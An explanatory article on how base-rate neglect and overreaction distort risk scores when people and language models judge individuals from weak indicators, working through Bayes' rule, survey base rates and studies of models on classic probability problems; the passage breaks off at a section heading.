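# Base-rate neglect and overreaction when language models label people high-risk

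## Base rates, risk scores and the errors a risk judgement can contain

Base-rate neglect and overreaction are two errors in estimating a probability from evidence. Both can occur when a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, judges a person from a few facts. For example, a model might read that a 16-year-old boy has poor grades, low mood and parents who seldom know where he is in the evening, and answer that he is at "high risk" of using drugs.

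Whether that answer is reasonable depends on two quantities that the description leaves out, the base rate and the strength of the indicators. The base rate is the share of a defined population that has the outcome. An indicator is a fact about a person that is more common among people with the outcome than among people without it. Its strength is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is. The base rate of drug use among all sixteen-year-olds in a country differs from the rate among sixteen-year-olds at an addiction clinic, and we can't tell which applies without knowing which population the boy comes from.

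### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the theorem that gives the correct way to combine a base rate with evidence. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so that a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the base rate expressed as odds, and the posterior odds are the odds a person should assign after seeing the evidence.

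In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, an outcome with a base rate of 1% occurs in 100 people and not in the other 9,900. A screening test flags people as high-risk. It correctly flags 90% of those with the outcome (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves unflagged 90% of those without it (its specificity). The test therefore produces 90 true flags and 990 false ones. The share of flagged people who have the outcome, called the positive predictive value (PPV) or precision, is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%.

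The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same number faster. A flag occurs in 90% of people with the outcome and 10% of people without it, so its likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 9 gives odds of 1 to 11, or a 1 in 12 chance. For an unflagged person, the likelihood ratio is one ninth, and the probability falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse because both start from the same 90 people. Dividing 90 by the 100 people who have the outcome gives a sensitivity of 90%, and dividing it by the 1,080 people flagged gives a PPV of 8.3%. Psychologists call this confusion the inverse fallacy. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, treats the second division as a base-rate correction in its own right, because it adjusts for how common the evidence is. Low mood, for example, is common both among people who use drugs and among people who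 don't. Experiments since about 1980 have found that people rate a frequent cue as a stronger predictor than a rare cue of equal worth. Shavit also proposes that people can fail at either correction separately, but no experiment has tested this yet.

### Scores, thresholds and flags

A risk score is a number between 0 and 1 given as the probability that a person has or will have the outcome. In the example, the correct scores are 0.083 for the 1,080 flagged people and 0.001 for the other 8,920. To turn scores into flags, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a person counts as high-risk. A threshold of 0.05 reproduces the test's flags, while one of 0.5 flags nobody.

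The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to a friendly conversation, a threshold of 0.05 may be sensible, and the 990 false flags are then an expected consequence of finding 90 people. Over-flagging means flagging more people than the evidence and the chosen threshold warrant, so false flags alone do not establish it. With a threshold of 0.5, however, all 1,080 flags would be over-flagging.

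A set of scores can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of people scored 0.3 have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the scores rank people with the outcome above people without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. The AUC here is 0.90. It would still be 0.90 if a model scored every flagged person 0.95 and everyone else 0.40, though those scores would be badly miscalibrated. A model that scored all 10,000 people 0.01 would be calibrated but useless for telling people apart, with an AUC of 0.5.

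### Two weights, two errors

The economist David Grether put the possible mistakes into one equation in 1980. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into a sum, and each term then gets a weight:

log posterior odds = α × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio

Under Bayes' rule, both weights are 1. Base-rate neglect is α below 1, and overreaction is β above 1. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, also list the opposite errors, over-weighting of the prior (α above 1) and under-inference (β below 1). The weights describe answers without explaining how a person or a model produced them.

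The table applies the equation to the screening example. Its last row shows a different kind of mistake, in which the weights are correct but the base rate is wrong.

| Case | α | β | Score if flagged | Score if not flagged | Mean score of the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 8.3% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| Base-rate neglect | 0.3 | 1 | 69% | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| Overreaction | 1 | 1.5 | 21% | 0.04% | 2.3% |
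| Both weights too low | 0.5 | 0.5 | 23% | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Base rate taken to be 10% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Either error can raise or lower the score. A low α pulls the starting point towards even odds, which raises it for a rare outcome and lowers it for one that most of the population has. A high β exaggerates the evidence, whether it suggests higher or lower risk, so the unflagged people in the third row look safer than they are.

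A single answer is not enough to identify which error produced it, because it gives one equation with two unknowns, α and β. The 69% in the second row could come from α = 0.3 with correct use of the evidence, from a correct α with β at about 2.46, or from α = 0.6 with β at about 1.63. It could also come from α = 0.2 with β at about 0.79, in which case the estimate is far too high even though the evidence got too little weight. An answer of 90% is more ambiguous still, because it could come from ignoring the base rate altogether (α = 0) or from repeating the test's sensitivity.

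Separating α from β takes more than one question. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a long review of the human experiments, explains which questions help. When the base rate is 50%, the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so α has no effect on the answer. With that base rate in the screening example, someone with α = 0.3 and β = 1 would answer 90%, while someone with α = 1 and β = 2.46 would answer 99.6%. Similarly, β has no effect when the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Benjamin also explains that the absolute sizes of the two weights matter, correcting a common belief that only their relative size does. In the fourth row of the table, the weights are equal, yet the score for a flagged person is nearly three times too high.

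### Over-prediction and overconfidence

Base-rate neglect and overreaction are errors in how an estimate responds to its inputs. Over-prediction and overconfidence describe a whole population's scores, and an evaluator can detect them without knowing how the scores were produced. Over-prediction means the average score is higher than the outcome's observed rate. All four faulty rows of the table over-predict, because their mean scores are above 1%. The AUC is 0.90 in every row, so checking discrimination alone would not reveal the problem.

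Overconfidence means that scores are too close to 0 or 1. Suppose a model scores half of a group 0.95 and the other half 0.05, but the outcome occurs in 80% of the first half and 20% of the second. The mean score equals the observed rate, so the model does not over-predict, but it is overconfident about both halves. The row with both weights too low shows the reverse, over-prediction with scores too close to the middle. Benjamin complains that writers use "overconfidence" for several distinct biases, including an overly optimistic view of one's own prospects, which is not relevant here.

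Over-prediction has causes besides a wrong α or β. A model may apply a clinic's base rate to the general public, as in the last row of the table, and reach 50% with no other error in its reasoning. Another cause is what Benjamin calls extreme-belief aversion, a reluctance to hold or state beliefs near certainty. Someone who never gives a probability below 10% will over-predict every outcome rarer than that, and in an experiment this looks much like base-rate neglect.

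### What experiments on people found

Kahneman and Tversky popularised the idea that people neglect base rates. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly and unsociable student, and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. The ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with how similar a separate group judged Tom to be to a typical student of each field, and −0.65 with the estimated size of the fields. More than 95% of the students thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, a single field that a third group had estimated to be about three times as large. The students relied on the sketch even though they doubted the projective personality tests it supposedly came from. Their median guess was that such tests would yield a correct first choice 23%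 of the time.

Their lawyer-engineer problem is the cleaner experiment because it isolates α. Participants read short descriptions of men and gave the probability that each was an engineer. One group was told that the descriptions came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other was told 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups saw the same descriptions, so the unknown likelihood ratio of a detail like a hobby of mathematical puzzles cancels when their odds are compared. The posterior odds should have differed between the groups by a factor of 5.44. The mean answers were 50% and 55%, which differ in odds by a factor of about 1.2 and correspond to an α of roughly 0.12.

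Participants did understand the base rate, since they correctly answered 30% and 70% when given no description. But a description of "Dick", written to give no clue to his profession, brought both groups to a median of 50%. Later replications with worthless descriptions have had mixed results, according to Benjamin. In a recent one, *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), participants weighed clues about two suspects in a series of thefts. Clues that favoured neither suspect often made people reset their estimate to exactly 50%, even after earlier evidence had pointed strongly one way. This almost never happened when people were instead told explicitly that there was "no new information". For an outcome with a base rate of 1%, a reset to 50% would be a very large error.

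Researchers still use the lawyer-engineer problem, often with more lopsided numbers. In *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues quote a version with 996 lawyers and 4 engineers, in which most people still choose "engineer". That choice is an error only if the description's likelihood ratio is below 249, which seems safe to assume for a description that mentions carpentry and puzzles. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues also found that the strength of the stereotype varies widely across popular test items. Language models can make the same kinds of errors. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured judgement biases in three 2024 models, using tasks with computable answers.

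People often neglect base rates even when they are told the likelihoods. In the cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Green. The correct probability that it was Green is 41%. In the best-known study of the problem, which Benjamin reviews, the most common answer was 80%, and only about a tenth of respondents came close to the right one. People neglect the base rate less when it seems causally relevant, for instance when they are told that 85% of the cabs involved in accidents are Blue. Professionals also make this kind of error. School psychologists assessing learning disability became more confident and less accurate when they received details about the child in addition to the base rate.

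People can neglect base rates and still under-react to evidence, so it is wrong, or at least incomplete, to describe them as overreacting to every piece of evidence. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, confirmed base-rate neglect among inexperienced or unpaid participants but found the evidence less clear for the rest. Benjamin's pooled analysis of experiments with urns and poker chips puts the average α at 0.60, and at 0.43 where participants had money at stake. It also puts β below 1, at about 0.70 after a single signal. An α of 0.60 and a β of 0.70 would give a flagged person in the screening example a score of about 23%, which is badly inflated despite the under-reaction to evidence. This is only an illustration, since drawing chips from an urn is very different from reading about a troubled teenager. For common outcomes, the effect reverses and estimates can be too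 low. In one experiment in the review, people started from a probability of 90%, saw evidence that should have raised it to 95%, and answered 70%.

In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases* (2023), Branch and Hegdé tested 23 people on problems about mammograms, breathalysers and reports of enemy snipers. They concluded that no single cause, including base-rate neglect, could account for the errors. The sample was small, but the conclusion fits the algebra above.

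Researchers are still studying what determines whether people overreact or underreact to information. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreacted to information when inferring a hidden state but overreacted to the same information when revising a forecast. If that carries over to judgements about people, asking "is he using drugs?" may lead to different errors from asking "will he reoffend?" Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, offer a model that predicts overreaction in complex settings with noisy signals.

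Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in laboratory experiments and betting markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. This is the result that bears most directly on short descriptions of people. In the main experiment, 500 people saw signals of 16 different strengths, starting from even odds so that α played no part. They updated too much on signals that were right less than 64% of the time (a likelihood ratio of about 1.8) and too little on stronger ones. Augenblick and colleagues estimate that people treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

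## What a few weak indicators justify saying about one person

To tell whether a model is too confident about someone, we need to know how much confidence the facts justify. For the teenager in the opening example, who has little parental monitoring, poor grades and low mood, we can estimate this from a base rate and three likelihood ratios.

### The teenager's score

In the 2024 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a large US government survey, 15.1% of adolescents aged 12 to 17 reported illicit drug use. *Interpretable Graph-Language Modeling for Detecting Youth Illicit Drug Use* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes this figure and defines illicit drug use to include cannabis and the misuse of prescription medicines as well as drugs like cocaine.

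A base rate of 15.1% is odds of 0.178 to 1. Suppose that each of the three indicators has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, an illustrative value for a weak indicator. If the indicators are independent, the ratios multiply:

0.178 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 1.04

Odds of 1.04 to 1 are a probability of 51%, so the three facts together raise the boy's probability of using drugs from about one in seven to about one in two. But the facts probably overlap. If together they multiply the odds by 3 instead of 5.8, the odds are 0.53 to 1 and the probability is 35%. He is then more than twice as likely to use drugs as the average adolescent, but it is still more likely that he doesn't.

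The same evidence leads to much lower scores for rarer outcomes. In the 2025 survey, 2.9% of adolescents reported attempting suicide in the past year, according to SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for substance abuse and mental health that runs it. The table keeps the likelihood ratios fixed to isolate the effect of the base rate. In reality they differ between outcomes, and low mood is presumably a stronger sign of a suicide attempt than of drug use.

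| Outcome | Base rate | Score if the indicators are independent (5.8) | Score if they overlap (3) | Combined ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit drug use | 15.1% | 51% | 35% | 5.6 |
| Suicide attempt in the past year | 2.9% | 15% | 8% | 33 |
| A hypothetical rare outcome | 1% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 99 |

We can also run the calculation backwards, from an answer to the strength of evidence it implies. If a model gives the teenager an 80% chance of using drugs, its answer implies that the description has a combined likelihood ratio of about 22. An answer of 90% implies a ratio of about 51. Three independent indicators would need a ratio of about 2.8 each to justify the 80%.

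### Indicators that overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the indicators are independent both among people with the outcome and among people without it. The teenager's indicators are almost certainly not independent in this way. Depressed adolescents often do worse at school whether or not they use drugs, so someone who already knows about the boy's mood learns less from his grades.

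Suppose that 36% of users and 20% of non-users have low mood, and that the same percentages have poor grades. Each indicator then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If the indicators were independent within each group, 13% of users and 4% of non-users would have both, and their combined likelihood ratio would be 3.24. But suppose poor grades are concentrated among adolescents with low mood, so that 60% of users with low mood and 50% of non-users with low mood also have poor grades. Then 21.6% of users and 10% of non-users have both, and the combined ratio is only 2.16. Poor grades still have a ratio of 1.8 on their own, but among adolescents with low mood their ratio is 60 to 50, or 1.2, so the ratio for low mood should be multiplied by 1.2 rather than 1.8.

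When two facts rarely occur together except in people with the outcome, multiplying their likelihood ratios understates the evidence they provide as a pair. The usual signs of a troubled adolescence tend to share causes, so multiplying their ratios is more likely to overstate the evidence.

Wei and Peng (2026), in *Time-Varying Environmental and Polygenic Predictors of Substance Use Initiation in Youth*, give some idea of how much real indicators overlap. They analysed 2,366 children of European ancestry in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a large US cohort, who were followed for roughly four years from about age nine and a half. Of some 350 possible predictors, 125 had a statistically significant association with starting cannabis when tested one at a time. In a joint model that retained 30 predictors, only the child's own rule-breaking behaviour remained significant.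 Some of that drop comes from a shortage of data, since only 100 of the children started using cannabis, too few to separate the effects of 30 related variables. Still, a file that lists ten family and school problems probably contains much less evidence than ten independent indicators would.

### What measured indicators are worth

The ABCD results can also be used to check the assumed ratio of 1.8 for parental monitoring. In one analysis, Wei and Peng found that children with higher monitoring had 0.43 times the odds of starting cannabis (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.88), so children with lower monitoring had about 2.3 times the odds of the others. The association did not hold in every robustness check.

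Using 2.3 as the likelihood ratio would be a mistake, because an odds ratio compares children with low monitoring to children with high monitoring, while the base rate covers both groups. Only 37% of the children counted as having high monitoring, so most were in the low group. By a rough conversion, about 79% of the children who started using cannabis were in the low group, as were 62% of those who did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The results for nicotine are similar. Children one standard deviation below average on monitoring started using nicotine at about 1.25 times the average child's rate, with other predictors equal.

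Rule-breaking was a much stronger indicator, with an odds ratio of 5.3 for starting cannabis. Because only 14% of the children were in the rule-breaking group, converting the odds ratio to a likelihood ratio reduces it less, to about 3.4. But only 4.2% of the sample started cannabis, so the estimated probability for a rule-breaking child rises only to about 13%.

Low mood is harder to check because the closest indicator in the study is how badly life events had made the children feel. The 31% with high scores on it had 2.4 times the odds of starting nicotine, which converts to a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. In the joint model for alcohol, however, children whose teachers reported more internalising problems, which include low mood and anxiety, started drinking at a slightly lower rate than others. Low mood may therefore be associated with higher risk for some substances and lower risk for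 others.

Likelihood ratios of 1.3 for monitoring, 1.7 for low mood and the assumed 1.8 for poor grades would give the teenager a score of 41% if the indicators were independent, and overlap would lower it. This is a loose estimate because the measured ratios come from younger children starting cannabis or nicotine, while the case concerns a 16-year-old's current use of any illicit drug. Still, it suggests that the illustrative ratios were not too low. With the two measured ratios, poor grades would need a likelihood ratio of about 10 to justify an answer of 80%.

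### The base rate is uncertain too

The 15.1% is an average over ages 12 to 17, and drug use rises steeply with age. Among people aged 18 to 25 the figure was 38.1%, so the rate for 16-year-olds is probably above 15.1%. If their rate were 25%, the teenager's score would be 66% with independent indicators and 50% with overlapping ones. A model's score of 60% might therefore reflect a defensible base rate. A fair test has to state the population or allow a range of answers.

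The base rate also depends on how the outcome is defined. Among Americans aged 12 or older in 2025, SAMHSA found that 21.2% had used marijuana in the past year, 3.1% had used hallucinogens and 0.3% had used illicitly made fentanyl. "Is he using drugs?" could refer to any of these. In 2024 the question about inhalants in SAMHSA's survey covered use "for fun or to get high", and in 2025 only "to get high". According to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, even this small change in wording affected the estimate of illicit drug use among adolescents enough that the detailed tables show no earlier years beside it.

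Some people also decline to answer. When the 2025 survey first asked adolescents about self-harm without suicidal intent, 11.2% said yes, 2.9% were unsure and 5.6% did not want to say. Even if every answer was truthful, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to almost 20%, depending on how many in the last two groups had self-harmed.

Finally, base rates change. Li and colleagues describe drug use among teenagers and young adults as rising, but SAMHSA reports that past-year illicit drug use fell between 2021 and 2025 in both the 12-to-17 and 18-to-25 age groups. Anyone who estimates the base rate from alarming accounts of youth drug use could easily set it too high.

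### Thousands of variables, six years ahead

Collecting more weak indicators does not necessarily make predictions about a person accurate. The best-known test of this for young people's lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. Hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families from survey data collected since the child's birth. No team predicted any outcome very accurately, and the best entries were only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables that an expert chose.

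Six outcomes is a small sample, and those six might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore returned to the same survey in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, including height, school suspension and selling drugs. The survey follows children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000, and it oversamples births to unmarried mothers. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, using more than 15,000 variables from birth to age 9, including answers from interviews with parents and teachers.

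Accuracy was measured with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than the average. The median was 0.02 for outcomes about the young person alone and 0.11 for outcomes about a parent. The best-predicted outcomes included whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53), which are all fairly stable or follow a regular course.

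The complex models predicted only slightly better than simple ones. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a regression on a single variable. The median gain in R² was 0.01, and only 0.06 for the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The gain was about 0.3 for height at 15, but adding the child's height percentile at age 9 to the simple model nearly closed that gap.

Calibrated risk scores with an R² of 0.03 can't vary much from person to person. Their R² equals the variance of the scores divided by the variance of the outcome, so with a base rate of 15.1%, the scores have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Most people would score between about 9% and 21%, and a model that scored many of them at 80% would be badly overconfident.

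However, R² can make a useful test look poor when the outcome is rare. The screening test in the previous section has an AUC of 0.90 but an R² of about 0.07, because even the people it flags have only an 8.3% chance of the outcome. A test with a low R² can therefore still rank people usefully, although it can't support confident scores for most of them.

The more important limit on these results is the six-year gap. Between 9 and 15 a child may change schools, lose a parent or make new friends, and no variable recorded at 9 can reflect those later changes. Detecting what someone is doing now is easier. In tests by Li and colleagues, conventional models trained on full sets of current survey answers reached an AUC of about 0.88 for youth drug use. The question about the teenager is also about the present, so the results of Cantrell and colleagues don't limit what a longer description of him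 could justify. They bear more directly on predictions such as whether he will drop out or be arrested by twenty.

The study was also limited to 2,121 families, far fewer than many government databases contain, and it tested standard machine-learning methods, not language models. Cantrell and colleagues leave open how well newer methods would do. They also point out that the type of information can matter more than the amount. In a recent study of births, a small survey gave better predictions than a large population register, mainly because it recorded whether people intended to have children.

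### The likelihood ratio a flag needs

The arithmetic in the teenager's case applies to any flag. For at least half of flagged people to have the outcome, the posterior odds must be at least 1, so the flag's likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − p)/p, where p is the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this old result from medical testing to tools that predict whether a defendant released before trial will commit a violent offence. In most US jurisdictions, 2% to 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial. The table shows the ratios needed for outcomes this rare and what a flag with a ratio of 4 would achieve.

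| Base rate | Ratio needed for a PPV of 25% | Ratio needed for a PPV of 50% | PPV if the ratio is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 31% |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 17% |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 11% |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 8% |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 4% |

Pollanen puts the likelihood ratios of existing tools at about 2 to 6. The best-documented figure is for COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants, and comes from public data on Broward County, Florida. COMPAS flagged as "high risk" for violence 39.6% of the people who went on to reoffend violently and 9.2% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. In those data, 17.3% of people reoffended violently, and the flag's PPV (the share of flagged people who did so) was 47%. The data used a broader definition of violent reoffending and covered a longer period than is usual before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a flag with the same likelihood ratio would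 have a PPV of 12%.

The range of 2 to 6 is less well supported than the formula. Apart from COMPAS, Pollanen infers it mostly from published AUCs, including a median of 0.68 in a review of 19 instruments. An AUC doesn't determine the likelihood ratio, which also depends on the threshold. A stricter threshold normally raises the ratio, but only to a limited extent. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with an AUC of 0.68 that flags only one non-offender in a thousand would still have a ratio below 8, and it would miss more than 99% of the people who offend. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either, because it leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged.

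One objection is that the base rates come from people whom judges chose to release. If detained defendants were more dangerous, the true base rate would be higher and the required ratio lower. Pollanen replies that doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would only reduce the required ratio from 32 to about 16. That seems right for moderate differences between the groups, though nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released.

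How indicators are recorded can weaken them further. Heavily policed people collect arrests and charges whether or not they are violent, so those entries become common among nonviolent people. Pollanen illustrates this with an invented example of ten moderately correlated markers, each present in 68% of people who will be violent. If each marker is present in 15% of everyone else, a flag based on the number of markers has a likelihood ratio of 57. If each is present in 35% of everyone else, it is still 1.9 times as common among the violent, slightly better than the teenager's indicators, but the flag's ratio falls to 4.2. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the rate of false flags, which fits this mechanism but does not establish it.

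The best reply to Pollanen's argument is that a flag that is usually wrong can still be useful if the response to it is mild. A response is worthwhile when the odds of the outcome exceed the harm of responding needlessly divided by the benefit of responding when it is warranted. Pollanen accepts that the results do not rule out predictive tools for milder interventions, and uses 50% only as a familiar benchmark. For detention, Pollanen cites a cost-benefit analysis by Stevenson and Mayson that puts the justified threshold well above 50%.

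Suppose an unnecessary conversation about drugs does a tenth as much harm as a needed one does good. Talking to the teenager is then worthwhile if the probability that he uses drugs is above a threshold of about 9%, or odds of 1 to 10. His score is 35%, so talking to him is sensible even though he probably doesn't use drugs. But the average adolescent, at 15.1%, is above the threshold too, so on these assumptions a school should talk to everyone, flagged or not. Flagging is useful for responses whose threshold lies between the base rate and the flagged person's score, such as a longer assessment that the school can't offer to every pupil.

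A mild response can be justified at a lower probability than a severe one, but choosing a mild response doesn't change the probability itself. A model could be right to recommend a conversation with this boy and still be wrong to put his chance of using drugs at 80%.

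## How models weigh a base rate against a description

Researchers mostly study how language models combine a base rate with evidence by giving them problems that psychologists once gave to people. The results seem to conflict. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, solves probability problems about coloured balls almost perfectly, but it nearly ignores the base rate when the evidence is a sketch of someone's personality. Much of the apparent conflict arises because some problems supply more information than others.

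### What each kind of test can reveal

*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) uses three kinds of problem. A structured problem gives every number, as the cab problem does. A semi-structured problem, such as the lawyer-engineer problem, gives the base rate but leaves the model to judge how strong the description is. An unstructured problem gives neither the base rate nor the strength of the description, so the model also has to recall the base rate. The question about the teenager in the opening example is unstructured.

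A researcher can estimate both weights in Grether's equation, α for the base rate and β for the evidence, by using structured problems that vary both and asking the model for a probability. Asking only which of two possibilities is more likely reveals less, because the answer depends only on whether α × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio is above or below zero, and halving both weights doesn't change that. A model with both weights at 0.5 would make every choice correctly, even though its probabilities would be wrong.

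Semi-structured problems isolate α if the researcher pairs one description with two base rates, as Kahneman and Tversky did:

ratio of posterior odds = (ratio of prior odds)^α

With base rates of 75% and 25%, the prior odds are 3 and 1/3, which differ by a factor of 9. If the model's odds also differ by a factor of 9, α is 1. If they differ by a factor of 3, α is 0.5, and if they are identical, α is 0. This design can't measure β, because nobody knows how strong the description really is.

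When a question is unstructured, the base rate the model assumes is unknown, as are α and β. Researchers can still ask the model for each component of its estimate separately and check whether its final answer is consistent with them. This tests only consistency, so a model could pass even if every component were wrong.

### Coloured balls and personality sketches

In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) tested three generations of ChatGPT on experiments originally run with people. Someone picks one of two bingo cages at random, with known odds, draws several balls from it, and asks which cage they came from. GPT-3.5 (2022) made the choice that Bayes' rule recommends 59% of the time, GPT-4 (2023) 78% and GPT-4o 86%, compared with 82% for people. The two newer models' errors were in close calls.

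When the models had to state probabilities, GPT-4o gave almost equal weight to the base rate and the sample, and its typical answers were nearly identical to the correct ones. GPT-3.5 often left the base rate out of its written reasoning. GPT-4 usually recognised that Bayes' rule applied but got the algebra wrong. GPT-4 also gave the base rate too much weight when choosing a cage and too little when stating a probability, so it is risky to treat α as a fixed trait of a model.

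Mu and colleagues preferred cages to personality sketches because, as Grether objected in 1978, the experimenter can't control what information a participant receives from a verbal description. That is a good reason to use cages when studying whether someone can apply Bayes' rule. But risk judgements about people usually start from verbal descriptions, and the same models do much worse with those.

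Li and Rui tested fifteen models on structured problems and found that the strongest ones, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better than people. They then gave six strong models a semi-structured problem about "Jason", one of 100 professors of computer science or the humanities. Computer scientists made up either 75% or 25% of the group. The table shows their results converted to α, alongside an average for people from several lawyer-engineer experiments.

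| Model | Description without clues | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

When the description contained no clues, four of the six models repeated the base rate, which is correct, while people's estimates drifted towards 50%. When the description fitted a stereotype, the models neglected the base rate at least as badly as people do, and mostly worse. So no single low α describes these models, which used the base rate only when they had no vivid description to use instead.

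GPT-4o gave Jason a 78% chance of being a computer scientist when 75% of the professors were computer scientists, and a 74% chance when 25% were. Under Bayes' rule, those answers imply a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for the description in the first case and 8.5 in the second, even though the description was the same. If the true ratio were 3, the correct answers would be 90% and 50%, so GPT-4o's estimate would have been too low when computer scientists were common and too high when they were rare.

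The models could work through Bayes' rule, and changing one word of the request, from "indicate" to "compute", could be enough to make them do it. Mu and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, which may also explain part of the gap between the two studies. Newer models that reason at length before answering may do the calculation unasked. In a limited test by Mu and colleagues, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 was close to perfect on the cages. But so was GPT-4o, and its α on the stereotyped descriptions was at most 0.10, so only a test on descriptions would show whether the models of 2026 still neglect base rates when they read about a person.

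In their unstructured test, Li and Rui described "Adam" in terms that fit a graduate student in agricultural and veterinary science, the smallest of three fields. The probabilities that five models gave for each field correlated negatively with the base rates (−0.84 to −0.95) and positively with the models' own ratings of how similar Adam was to a student in that field (0.87 to 0.98). Students in Kahneman and Tversky's Tom W. study showed the same pattern.

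These correlations alone don't establish base-rate neglect. Li and Rui deliberately matched the description to the rarest field, and a strong enough description would produce the same pattern under Bayes' rule. The inconsistency between the models' answers is better evidence. When asked how probable such a description was for students inside and outside the field, the models gave answers that implied a likelihood ratio near 1, which should have left their final probabilities close to the base rates. Either the final probabilities or the stated likelihoods were wrong, and the test can't show which.

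### Larger batteries

Several groups have included base-rate neglect in broad batteries of bias tests. These cover more models but give less detail about this particular error.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put each of sixteen classic questions 100 times to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. On a question from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 work on base rates, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time. Claude 3 Opus never did, and about 90% of its answers matched neither Bayes' rule nor the usual human mistake.

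Newer and larger models did better. On the ten questions about beliefs, the large models were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than their predecessors, and about 24 points more likely than smaller models of their own generation. Among Google's models, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

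The three models with perfect scores on the base-rate question were also in Li and Rui's experiment, where none had an α above 0.43 for a stereotyped description. These results are compatible because asking one question 100 times measures only how reliably a model answers that question, which is also why the scores are all 0% or 100%. The question is famous and dates from 1973, so it may appear many times in the training data, along with its answer.

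Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) included base-rate neglect in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, a benchmark that also covers psychology, economics and game theory. Among models ranging from Llama 2 and Vicuna to GPT-4o, they found that larger ones were more rational overall, though an overall score can improve while base-rate neglect stays the same. They also found that models behaved more rationally in concrete scenarios than in abstract ones, roughly the opposite of the contrast between the cages and Jason.

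In CogBias, Huang and colleagues compared models' answers to paired questions, one with a feature that triggers a bias and one without it. On a 100-point scale, the average shift in the judgement questions was 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 4.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B. These figures combine base-rate neglect with anchoring, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a small average shift doesn't rule out large errors on base-rate questions.

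Repeating each question matters in all of these tests, because a study that asks only once may mistake noise for a bias or miss a real one. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that models favoured personality traits over a stated base rate, and that ChatGPT-4 often gave different answers to the same prompt. Li and Rui dealt with this variation by repeating each question until the average was stable.

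### When one clue becomes conclusive

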